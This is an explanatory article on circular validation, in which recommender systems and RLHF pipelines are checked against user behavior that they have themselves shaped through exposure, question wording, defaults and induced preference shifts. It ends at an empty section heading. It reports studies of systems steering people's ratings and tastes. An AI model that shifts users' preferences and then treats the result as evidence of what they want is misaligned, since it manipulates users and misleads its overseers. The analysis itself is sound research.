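# Circular validation when an AI system has shaped the behavior used to check its values

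## How a system infers what people value and is then checked against their behavior

Circular validation is a flaw in the testing of AI systems that estimate what people value from their behavior. Such systems are common. Music apps use skips and replays, online shops use purchases, and chatbot companies use users' judgments of which of two answers was better. The system acts on its estimate, and its developers check the estimate against what the same people do next. If the system's recommendations, questions or advice have changed that later behavior, a close match may reflect the system's influence rather than an accurate estimate of what people value.

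The problem concerns recommender systems, which pick items for each user, and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques model a person's preferences as one static reward function. But preferences change, and the AI system itself can change them.

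### From choices to numbers

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how much a person values it. For a music app, it might assign 2 to a jazz ballad, 1 to a pop single, and −3 to a track the listener can't stand. The app can't observe these numbers directly, so it has to infer them from the listener's behavior.

One family of methods for inferring what people value is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that scores well on a known reward function, while the inverse version starts from behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The result is an inferred reward, which is the reward function a system estimates from a person's choices, ratings or other behavior. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses the method to look for the rewards behind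 people's public activity on Reddit.

To get from choices to rewards, the software needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. People are inconsistent, so the usual assumption is that they pick better options more often, though not always. In the standard model, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of picking an option rises with the exponential of its reward. For a listener choosing between a jazz track and a pop track:

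$$P(\text{jazz}) = \frac{e^{\beta r_{\text{jazz}}}}{e^{\beta r_{\text{jazz}}} + e^{\beta r_{\text{pop}}}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward of each track, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the listener chooses the track with the higher reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard approaches treat $\beta$ as a fixed number that represents how noisy human feedback is overall.

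If the rewards are 2 for jazz and 1 for pop, and $\beta$ is 1, the probability that a person chooses jazz is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. For a given $\beta$, only the gap between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. With a gap of 0.2, the probability drops to 55%. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats this drop as realistic, since people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. With the original rewards, raising $\beta$ to 3 increases the probability from 73% to 95%.

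In practice, the software works backward from choices to values. The app has logged 73 jazz picks in 100 such pairings, and the software uses ordinary maximum likelihood to find the value gap that makes this record most probable. With $\beta$ held at 1, the gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists call the two-option version of this model the binary logit.

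With more than two options, the denominator sums the exponentials for all of them. *GraphRAG-IRL* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for films and short videos. A small neural network computes each item's reward from features such as its category, popularity and similarity to what the user has liked before. Training adjusts the network to give the items users went on to choose as much probability as possible.

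The formula has a place for the options on offer. It has none for anything the app did to the listener before the choice.

### The usual checks

Once developers have inferred a reward, they need to check whether it is right. In *MTRec* (2025), researchers at Huawei and three universities infer a "mental reward", meant to capture how satisfied a viewer privately is with each video. They write that evaluating it directly is almost impossible, because nobody has true values to compare it with. That leaves behavioral validation, which checks an inferred reward by how well it predicts people's later behavior or by how much approval that behavior shows.

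The easiest check is to hide some of people's choices and try to predict them. Liang and colleagues set aside the last film each user liked on MovieLens, a film-rating site, and mixed it with 99 films drawn at random. Their best model that didn't use a language model put the right film in its top ten for 45% of 608 users. Random ordering did so for 11% and ranking by popularity for 36%, so much of the model's score can be matched without knowing anything about the individual user.

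Ratings give a more explicit signal. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared several forecasts with the ratings that MovieLens members later entered for 551 member-film pairs. The site's predictions correlated 0.34 with those ratings, and recommenders that the researchers trained on the site's data reached 0.54 to 0.59. The members' own guesses, made before they had seen the film, reached 0.69.

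Commercial platforms mostly count clicks or minutes watched, and they compare versions of a system by A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old version or the new one. The *MTRec* team ran such a test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Average viewing time rose by about 7% over seven days, which the team took as a sign of better recommendations. They had started the project because clicks can mislead, since a person may click on a headline and then dislike the article. Viewing time is also a measure of behavior, and it too can differ from satisfaction.

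All these checks assume that the behavior would have been the same without the system. If so, the behavior is an independent standard. But a member who has just guessed four stars might later award four stars partly because of the guess. Chen and colleagues therefore also examined films that members had rated years before and now reported as unseen. The guess could not have influenced a rating that already existed, and the correlation was still 0.67.

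An A/B test is designed to detect a change in behavior, so the assumption takes a different form. Random assignment is good evidence that the new recommender caused the extra viewing. But to conclude that it also infers what viewers want more accurately, we have to assume that viewers in both groups want the same things and that the extra minutes come from serving those wants better. A recommender that made people want short videos more would also raise viewing time. Nothing in the *MTRec* results suggests that this happened, but a seven-day count of minutes could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

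### The loop

When the assumption fails, testing goes round in a loop of four steps:

1. **Infer.** The system estimates a reward function from a person's past behavior.
2. **Deploy.** The estimate goes into a live policy, the rule by which the system decides what to show, say or do.
3. **Behavior changes.** People respond to the policy, and some of what they now choose, rate or want differs from what it would have been.
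4. **Validate.** Developers compare the estimate with the new behavior and count agreement as evidence that the estimate was right.

Circular validation is behavioral validation that uses behavior the tested system has altered. In the example of the listener who picked jazz 73 times in 100, the app infers a taste for jazz and starts to put the jazz track first and play it automatically. Jazz picks rise to 90 in 100. The accuracy of a developer who predicts jazz every time therefore rises from 73% to 90%, and refitting the choice model widens the reward gap from 1.0 to 2.2. Yet the listener may like jazz only as much as before. The new log is also the training data for the next estimate, so step four leads back to step one.

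In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a similar cycle for social media feeds and chatbots. The service tracks what a user does, infers things about them and adjusts what it offers next, and the user's reaction starts the next round. They conclude that repeated selection is not necessarily evidence of a fixed, independent preference, because it may reflect a taste the person already had, the effect of earlier exposure, or both. With chatbots, a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. Li and colleagues suspect that the loop is tighter with chatbots than with feeds, because a chatbot can compose a new answer to the user's latest objection, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

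Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that standard engagement metrics do not count a change in users' preferences as good or bad. A recommender could therefore overwrite a user's preferences completely and still appear to perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged. Carroll and colleagues wrote that, as of 2022, nobody had measured how often recommenders do anything like this.

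When the test is circular, a match between the app's estimate and the listener's behavior is weaker evidence than it appears, because the app's own influence could also have produced it. The estimate may still be right, since the listener may have loved jazz all along.

### Three routes, one music app

Step three can happen in more than one way, and a music app shows them all.

The simplest way a system shapes behavior is by changing the options people have. A listener's exposure is the music the app offered them, and so what they could choose from. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) report that users' own searches and algorithmic recommendations each account for a substantial amount of listening on Spotify. A listening history is therefore partly a record of what the software offered. If an app fills someone's playlists with jazz, they will play more jazz even if their taste hasn't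 changed.

The app can also affect how people express a preference, through a star rating, a thumbs-up or a skip. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) played song excerpts to thirty people whose likes and dislikes they had already recorded. Before each excerpt, listeners were given a recommender's prediction that they would like or dislike it. A "dislike" prediction lowered the ratings of songs people liked by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and a "like" prediction raised the ratings of disliked songs by 0.55. "Dislike" predictions lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point more when they came from a recommender that was right 80% of the time than from one that was right 20% of the time. So the more accurate recommender had more influence on the ratings that might be used to check it. Cheung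 and colleagues interpret the result as a change in people's value judgments. Ratings alone can't establish this, because a listener might have enjoyed a song just as much and still rated it lower.

The preference itself may also change. An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants that would not have happened without the system. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) sent 110 people with little knowledge of electronic music a three-minute mix of it every weekday for four weeks. Four weeks after the last mix, the share of people open to the genre had risen from 73% to 86% in the group with more varied mixes, and from 76% to 82% in the other. The timing suggests that the change was more durable than a momentary reaction. But both groups received mixes, so the study cannot show how much openness would have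 changed without recommendations.

The routes are hard to tell apart in real data. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) had Spotify users pick an unfamiliar genre and explore it over six weeks. The users' most-played tracks shifted somewhat toward the genre. The shift was larger among users randomly assigned a first playlist that was more typical of the genre and less tailored to their existing taste. Liang and Willemsen caution that they cannot tell whether the tool or some outside factor caused the overall shift. The random assignment makes the difference between the two groups more trustworthy, but it doesn't show which route produced that difference. Liang and Willemsen saved the playlists to users' accounts and asked them to listen, so the most-played tracks could have shifted through the options alone.

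Removing the app's influence would help distinguish changes in the listener's options, ratings and preferences. If only the options had changed, the listener should return to their old choices once the old options are restored. If seeing the app's prediction had biased a rating, the bias should disappear when the listener rates the song again without seeing the prediction. If the listener's preference had changed, that change would persist in both tests.

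### Why influence alone is no fault

Influence is not wrong in itself. A good music teacher leaves pupils wanting to hear things they once found dull, and a good doctor may leave a patient wanting to exercise. Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment* that people working in moral education and public health shape preferences on purpose and regard this as part of their job. Li and colleagues argue that because chatbot advice is often meant to change what people believe or do, anyone who alleges harm has to name the harm and connect it to the system. People's preferences also change without any influence from software, so a change in preference is not by itself a sign of interference.

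Sometimes users ask a system to influence them. In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) let participants choose a genre they did not yet know, then recommended 120 songs to each in six steps. Some went straight to the new genre, while others approached it gradually from music they already liked. Among the 21 people who finished, the gradual group ended with an average affinity for the genre of 4.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.94 for the direct group. Only six people were in the direct group, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

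This study shows that whether an influence is acceptable is a separate question from whether the resulting behavior is good evidence. The participants' growing affinity for the genre is a fair measure of whether the gradual method works, since the aim was to change their taste, but it would be a poor measure of whether the recommender had correctly detected a liking for the genre at the start.

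## When the system controls the options people see and the questions they answer

A music app chooses which tracks to offer, how to word questions and what the default settings are. Each of these choices can change the log that developers use to check their estimate of listeners' tastes, even if those tastes stay the same.

### Clicks depend on exposure as well as taste

Listeners can only click on tracks that the app shows them. The probability of a click on a particular track is therefore a product:

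$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{shown})$$

The app's policy determines $P(\text{shown})$, the chance that a track appears on the screen. The listener's taste affects $P(\text{click} \mid \text{shown})$, the chance of a click once the track is there.

Suppose an app has one slot on its home screen and fills it on 10,000 visits, mostly with a pop single and sometimes with a jazz ballad:

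| Track | Times shown | Click rate when shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop single | 9,000 | 10% | 900 |
| Jazz ballad | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |

The single has three times as many clicks as the ballad but only a third of its click rate. A developer who compares total clicks will conclude that listeners prefer the single, show it more, and see the gap in clicks widen. If the app stops showing the ballad, its clicks fall to zero, and the developer can no longer tell from the log whether listeners dislike it or never saw it.

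This distortion is called exposure bias. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes overexposure, as in the table, from competition, which arises when a system tends to place some items next to popular alternatives and others next to unpopular ones. Because of competition, click rates aren't a pure measure of taste either. The ballad's 30% click rate would probably fall if the app always showed the ballad beside the listener's favorite song.

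Click rates also depend on who sees the item. KuaiRand, a public log from the short-video app Kuaishou, lets researchers measure how much exposure matters because the app sometimes replaced a recommended video with one picked at random. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos under both conditions. On average, users watched 34% of a video's length when the recommender had served it normally and 13% when it had been picked at random. Some of that gap is presumably due to the recommender doing its job of sending videos to people who will enjoy them, but using the 34% to measure the videos' general appeal would greatly overstate it.

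The ranking of content held up better. Across 38 categories, the order under normal serving correlated 0.78 with the order under random insertion, and seven of the top ten categories were the same. But this comparison leaves out the most extreme cases of exposure bias, the about 1,800 videos that reached these users only through random insertion. When Zhang and colleagues used every video in each log, the correlation dropped slightly, to 0.75.

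### Simulating the loop

Real logs don't record users' true tastes, so researchers can't use them to measure how far exposure has pulled behavior away from those tastes. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) avoided this problem in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* by simulating users whose tastes they set themselves. They use "algorithmic confounding" to describe what goes wrong when a platform models user behavior without accounting for its own recommendations.

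In the simulation, each of 100 users has a fixed utility for every item, a number between 0 and 1. Users know about 98% of this utility before they choose, and the recommender knows none of it. At each step a user picks one new item, the one with the highest value of

$$n^{-0.8} \times \text{known utility}$$

where $n$ is the item's position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the item in first place to beat it. Ten new items arrive at every step, and the software mixes them into everyone's list.

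Chaney and colleagues tested four ordinary recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one by how well their attributes matched the user's past choices, and one by what the user's social contacts had chosen. The fourth used matrix factorization, which describes each user and item with a few numbers learned from everyone's choices. For comparison, the researchers added a recommender that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew the true utilities. In some runs, the recommenders learned once, after 50 steps, and then operated for another 50. In others, they relearned from all the accumulated choices at every step after the tenth. (The paper also gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, which doesn't fit these schedules.)

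To measure homogeneity, the researchers paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two users have chosen 50 items each and share 20 of them, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. They then compared this result with the same pair's result under ideal recommendations.

When the recommenders learned only once, users' behavior became slightly more alike and then drifted back. With constant retraining, every recommender except the random one made users' behavior more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the excess grew with each cycle. Utility did not rise to match, and the users who did worst relative to the ideal were generally the most homogenized. Users' tastes were fixed by design, so none of this convergence came from a change in what they wanted. A developer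 who saw only the log could easily have concluded that the system had discovered shared tastes.

Chaney and colleagues also warned that testing a new recommender on choices people made under an old one favors systems that resemble the old one. One of their examples is MovieLens, the film site that Liang and colleagues used to test their inferred rewards. MovieLens recommends films by collaborative filtering, which learns from patterns in many users' behavior, so other collaborative-filtering systems will probably do well on its data.

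Later work has supported the basic mechanism and narrowed the conclusion. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran 400 trials per recommender where Chaney and colleagues had run ten, and got qualitatively similar results. But *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that simulation studies of recommenders differ so much in approach, and disclose so little about their methods, that their findings are hard to interpret or generalize.

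*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a simulation that starts from Amazon shopping data. The loop made individual shoppers' purchases more varied but concentrated overall demand on a few popular products, and shoppers became more alike only under some recommenders. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also stresses that modeling choices shape what such simulations find. The 2017 result is best read as proof that exposure alone can make behavior converge, and it gives little guidance on how often this happens on real platforms.

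### How a few songs can reverse a test

Real ratings can show whether exposure bias leads developers to pick the wrong system, if the same people also rated items chosen at random. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) found two such datasets for *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*. In one, Yahoo! users rated songs in the ordinary way, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs. In the other, 290 people each rated 24 coats they picked themselves in a simulated online store and 16 random ones.

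The researchers scored recommenders from 0 to 1 by how near the top they ranked the items people liked. Bayesian personalized ranking beat matrix factorization on ordinary Yahoo! ratings, 0.270 to 0.266, but lost on the random songs, 0.169 to 0.172. Both differences were small but statistically significant. Five of the 1,000 songs caused the reversal. They accounted for 8% of the test ratings, and Bayesian personalized ranking led 0.622 to 0.330 on those ratings but trailed 0.218 to 0.250 on the other 92%.

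The name in the title comes from statistics. In a classic study of kidney stones, one treatment had the higher success rate for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large stones (73% against 69%), but the lower rate overall (78% against 83%), because doctors had used it on more of the hard cases. The Yahoo! reversal is a looser example, because matrix factorization won in only one of the two groups of songs. It lost on the five songs with the most ratings, which had enough weight to decide the overall result.

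Jadidinejad and colleagues then ranked 104 models and measured how well the ordinary test reproduced the ranking from random items, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.62 for the songs and 0.20 for the coats. They proposed scoring heavily and lightly exposed items separately and weighting each score by its share of the ratings, which raised agreement to 0.71 for the songs and 0.28 for the coats. Ignoring the few most exposed items worked much better for the coats, raising agreement to 0.51.

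Neither of the study's datasets records how likely the original system was to show each item, so the researchers had to estimate this from the number of ratings each item had received. This weakens the study because a song that Yahoo! promoted heavily can have as many ratings as a song that people went looking for.

### Correcting for what the app showed

If an app does record these probabilities, developers can correct for them. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, where an item's propensity is the probability that the app would show it. A click on something the app rarely shows counts for more. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the usual formula for estimating how well a new policy $\pi$ would have done, using data collected under an old policy $\pi_0$:

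$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of visits. For visit $i$, $a_i$ is the item shown, $x_i$ is what the app knew about the listener, and $r_i$ is 1 if the listener clicked and 0 otherwise.

In the example of the single and the ballad, the old policy showed the single with probability 0.9 and the ballad with probability 0.1. A new policy that always shows the ballad would show it with probability 1, so each of the ballad's 300 clicks counts as 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is 3,000 clicks in 10,000 visits, or 30%. For a policy that always shows the single, each of its 900 clicks counts as 1/0.9, which gives 1,000 clicks, or 10%, so the ballad now ranks first.

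Simple division of clicks by showings would have given the same answer. The method becomes useful when an app picks its audience. Suppose half of the visits come from jazz fans, and the app showed the ballad on 18% of the fans' visits (900 times) and on 2% of everyone else's (100 times). The fans clicked 288 times and the others 12 times, so the total is still 300. The weighted count is

$$\frac{288}{0.18} + \frac{12}{0.02} = 1{,}600 + 600 = 2{,}200$$

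or 22% of all visits. That is the click rate to expect if the app played the ballad to everybody. The raw rate of 30% was too high because the app had mostly picked people who already liked jazz.

The example also shows the method's main practical problem, which is instability. Each of the 12 clicks from other listeners counts as 50, so two extra clicks by chance would raise the estimate by a percentage point. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that this instability makes the method hard to use when propensities are small. If a propensity is zero, there are no clicks to reweight.

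Early results were discouraging. When Jadidinejad and colleagues applied inverse propensity weighting with their estimated propensities, agreement with the random-item ranking rose only from 0.62 to 0.64 for the songs and from 0.20 to 0.23 for the coats, and neither improvement was statistically significant. The 2022 paper that supplies the formula above describes such methods as "not viable in production".

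*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Netflix now serves a small share of its traffic with artwork picked at random according to known probabilities. Netflix therefore doesn't have to estimate propensities, and the team considers this the most important ingredient of an offline test that tracks real outcomes. The tracking is still imperfect. One candidate model gained 2.2% offline on one type of artwork but made no significant difference to Netflix's main discovery metric in an A/B test.

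Even perfect weighting corrects only for which songs the app showed, not for how hearing them changed the listeners. Suppose that after a month of hearing the pop single on nine visits out of ten, listeners click on it 20% of the time instead of 10%. If the app then fills the slot at random and weights the clicks correctly, its estimate will be 20%, which is accurate for the listeners as they are now. But the calculation doesn't include the original 10% or the reason for the rise, which could be familiarity, habit or a real change in taste.

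Responses can also depend on earlier ones within a single session, as when one song in a playlist affects the reaction to the next. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (2020) shows in simulations that existing estimators become biased or extremely unstable when this happens, and proposes one that accounts for the dependence. The new estimator still estimates how much approval or listening a policy would produce, so a policy that produces more by changing the listener gets a higher estimate.

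### Teaching people to answer as the software expects

A system can also influence how people state their preferences. Cheung and colleagues found that a recommender's predictions shifted listeners' song ratings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) set out to shift people's answers to make them easier to learn from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and software infers a reward function from their answers. To do this, the software uses a preference model, which is an assumed rule for how rewards determine people's answers. If people don't follow that rule, the inferred reward may be wrong. Researchers have usually responded by looking for a rule that describes people better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the rule the software already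 used.

The participants watched pairs of short drives by a delivery van on a grid and picked the drive they preferred from each pair. They had first learned that a normal move lost 1 point, a coin earned 1, reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. The researchers therefore knew the true reward function and could compare any estimate with it.

The study focuses on two rules. Partial return is the number of points the van collects during the clip. Regret is the number of points it gives up compared with the best possible driving. Suppose one van picks up two coins while heading away from the destination and scores −1, while a second van heads straight for the destination and scores −3. At best, the first van can still finish with 39 points and the second with 43. Partial return favors the first van by 2 points, while regret favors the second by 4. With $\beta$ at 1,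 the Boltzmann formula gives an 88% probability that a person prefers the first van under partial return and a 2% probability under regret.

The researchers tried three interventions, each with a control group. In the first experiment, the screen showed the partial return or regret of each drive, without instructions to use it. This was a proof of concept, because in practice nobody knows the true reward function needed to calculate these numbers. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practiced judging drives by it, with feedback. A follow-up taught the rule in the van game, then tested people on a spaceship game with different point values.

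The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage them to judge by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Because luck then affected the results, the researchers also targeted the rule "change in expected return", which credits a van for ending up somewhere good even if the decision that took it there was poor.

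The table gives the share of answers that matched each rule:

| Intervention | Target rule | People (influenced / control) | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
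| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the numbers and training people in the same game had significant effects for both rules. Training people for a new game and rewording the question had significant effects only for partial return. The researchers suspect that the training had no significant effect for regret because learning to calculate it and then learning a second game wore people out. With tunnels, neither question significantly moved answers toward the rule it was meant to encourage. But "Which path do you prefer to start with?",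 which was meant to encourage answers based on change in expected return, significantly moved them toward regret.

All the experiments except the first had small samples. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 recruits from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. The significance tests also treat every answer as a separate observation, though each person gave up to 50, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results.

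### When agreement stops being evidence

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions changed only how people expressed their values, since the point values stayed the same throughout. If people and software follow the same rule, the software should interpret the answers more accurately. Survey answers are similarly easier to interpret correctly when everyone understands "often" the same way.

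To test this, the researchers had the software infer a reward function from each group's answers and use it to plan the van's route. In most comparisons, the influenced answers led to near-optimal driving more often than the control answers did. This is good evidence for the argument because the interventions could not have altered the true point values used to judge the driving.

Higher agreement did not always lead to better reward functions. Training people to use partial return in the van game raised agreement from 54% to 76%, yet the software often failed to learn a good reward function from their answers. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the pairs of drives they used. If every move is worth 5 points more, two three-move drives both gain 15 points and the gap between them stays the same, so partial return predicts the same answers for both sets of values. But if every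 move earns points, the van can keep raising its score by never arriving. Answers can rule out such a reward function only if one drive in the pair ends early, and the results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs like this. In the spaceship game, training toward regret left agreement unchanged but still led to better reward functions.

Agreement after training is even weaker evidence that a rule describes how people naturally judge. In the van game, the group trained on partial return matched that rule in 75.5% of answers, and the group trained on regret matched regret in 75.4%. From those figures alone, the two conflicting rules would seem equally accurate. But the control group, which learned neither rule, matched regret in 69% of answers and partial return in 54%. So regret better predicts how untrained people judge, though training can get people to follow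 either rule.

People could also follow a rule without endorsing it. On a seven-point scale of how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, the partial-return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3. In the test itself, the researchers asked the partial-return group which path had the highest "score so far" rather than which path they preferred, so a matching answer shows only that someone can add up points.

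A company that collects judgments of chatbot answers has no known point values to check its model against. If it trains its raters to apply a rule, fits a model that assumes the rule, and finds that the model predicts the raters' answers well, the training alone could explain the fit. The result would still be a useful check that the raters had understood their instructions. But to find out whether the model describes how people judge, the company would need answers from people it had not trained. To find out whether the inferred reward is correct, it would also need a standard other than agreement with the trained raters.

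### Default settings

Default settings can have a similar effect without any training, because people can "choose" a default by doing nothing. They may like it, but they may also have overlooked it, decided it wasn't worth the trouble to change, or taken it as advice.

Suppose a music app introduces autoplay and turns it on by default for a random half of its users and off for the rest. A month later, autoplay is on for 85% of the first half and 40% of the second. If the developers treat each setting as a choice and apply the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ at 1, they will infer that the reward for autoplay is $\ln(85/15) \approx 1.73$ higher than the reward for no autoplay in the first group, and $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$ lower in the second. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups had such different tastes to begin with.

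With both groups, the developers can try to separate how much people like autoplay from the default's effect. If the default adds the same amount $d$ to whichever option it favors, and $r$ is the real difference in reward, then $r + d = 1.73$ and $r - d = -0.41$. This gives $r \approx 0.66$, so about 66% would pick autoplay if there were no default.

But the same data fit another explanation. Perhaps 40% of people will always switch autoplay on, 15% will always switch it off, and 45% leave any setting as they find it. Among those who choose, 73% want autoplay, and the settings of the other 45% don't show what they want. The developers can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

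Most apps launch with a single default, so their developers would see only one of the two groups. They would infer that people like autoplay if it was on by default, and that people don't if it was off. If they checked either estimate against next month's settings, it would predict them well, because most people who leave a setting alone this month will leave it alone next month too.

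## When the system changes what people want

Options, questions and defaults can distort an app's log even if listeners' tastes never change. Researchers have studied changing tastes with mathematical models of drifting interest and experiments on people.

### A model of drifting interest

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modeled a user whose interest in an item can change every time a recommender shows it. They write the interest at step $t$ as $\mu_t$, a number that is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. In their simulations, interest determines the chance of a click, and the response then changes the interest:

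$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_t}} \qquad\qquad \mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\mu_t + \delta & \text{after a click}\\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{after no click}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and a listener's interest in jazz starts at 1. The listener clicks 73% of the time, so each jazz track shown raises interest by an average of 0.0046 (0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01), which makes the next click slightly more likely. By the time interest reaches 3, the listener clicks 95% of the time and gains about 0.009 per track. A listener who starts at −1 drifts downward in the same way. If an app shows the same tracks to two people with mild, opposite leanings, one can therefore end up loving jazz and the other hating it.

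Jiang and colleagues call this kind of runaway change degeneracy. They measure how far a user's interests have moved as the distance between current and initial interests across all items, $\lVert\mu_t - \mu_0\rVert$. Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, this distance exceeds any given limit at some point, though it may shrink again afterward. Interest is strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance eventually exceeds any given limit and stays above it.

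The two main theorems concern a single item shown repeatedly, so the recommender's choices play no role. The first theorem assumes a threshold of interest. At or above it, each showing has some chance of raising interest, and at or below it, some chance of lowering interest. A continuity condition keeps these chances from approaching zero within any bounded range. These assumptions imply weak degeneracy. The proof shows that some fixed number of showings always has at least a small chance of pushing interest out of the range, so if the showings continue forever, the probability that interest stays inside is zero.

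The second theorem adds two assumptions. No single showing can change interest by more than a fixed amount, and once interest is far enough from zero, it moves further away on average, by an amount that doesn't dwindle. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity, which is strong degeneracy.

The first theorem can hold even if an interest stays near its starting level nearly all the time. Suppose an interest always tends to return to that level, while normally distributed shocks keep moving it away. It meets the theorem's assumptions, and over endless time some run of shocks will carry it past any limit. The second theorem produces runaway tastes by assuming an outward push, and it doesn't show that people have one. Even in the paper's own simulation, only some items have this push. Jiang and colleagues drew each item's $\delta$ from between −0.01 and 0.01 and applied the second theorem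 to all of them, but when $\delta$ is negative a click lowers interest, which pulls it back toward zero.

The simulation ran for 5,000 steps and displayed five of 100 items at each step. One recommender picked items at random. Two used standard methods for learning from clicks. A fourth knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five highest, and a fifth knew every $\delta$ and showed the items that clicks would reinforce most. Under every recommender except the random one, the items on display and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five. Interests moved fastest under the recommender that knew every $\delta$, followed by the one that knew the user's current interests, then the two that had to learn, then the random one. In this model, therefore, perfect accuracy about the user's interests at each step sped up the change in those interests.

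Jiang and colleagues found that drift slowed or stopped if the catalog kept growing and the recommender kept exploring, because no item was then shown endlessly. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, found that random noise in a user's interest didn't prevent runaway drift, but occasional resets did, as when someone tires of a genre or takes up something new. If interest grows by at most 0.005 per showing on average, and each showing has a 1% chance of resetting it completely, the average gain can't exceed about 0.5.

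Interest can also settle down by itself. An appendix to the 2019 paper works through the simplest case:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

With $k = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, an interest of 1 grows by 10% at every step without limit. With $k = -0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, it climbs toward 2 and levels off. The second case isn't degenerate, but under the click formula above, it still raises the listener's chance of clicking from 73% to 88%. A change that large is enough to spoil a test, so a developer shouldn't be much reassured by the absence of runaway drift.

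Neither paper measured anyone's interests, which Jiang and colleagues point out are not directly observable. Experiments would be needed to show whether real people's interests drift, and in which of these ways.

### Ratings that pull people toward them

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), an early demonstration, reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people rated television programs immediately after watching, when they needed little outside help to say how much they liked them. The system's displayed rating still influenced their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

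The University of Minnesota's Carlson School describes a later experiment by the same group in which each additional star in a song's recommendation raised what people were willing to pay for it by 10–15%. A higher price is harder to dismiss as a careless answer than a higher rating. But buyers could pay more because they take the stars as information about quality, without any change in taste.

### Choosing a human or an AI to confide in

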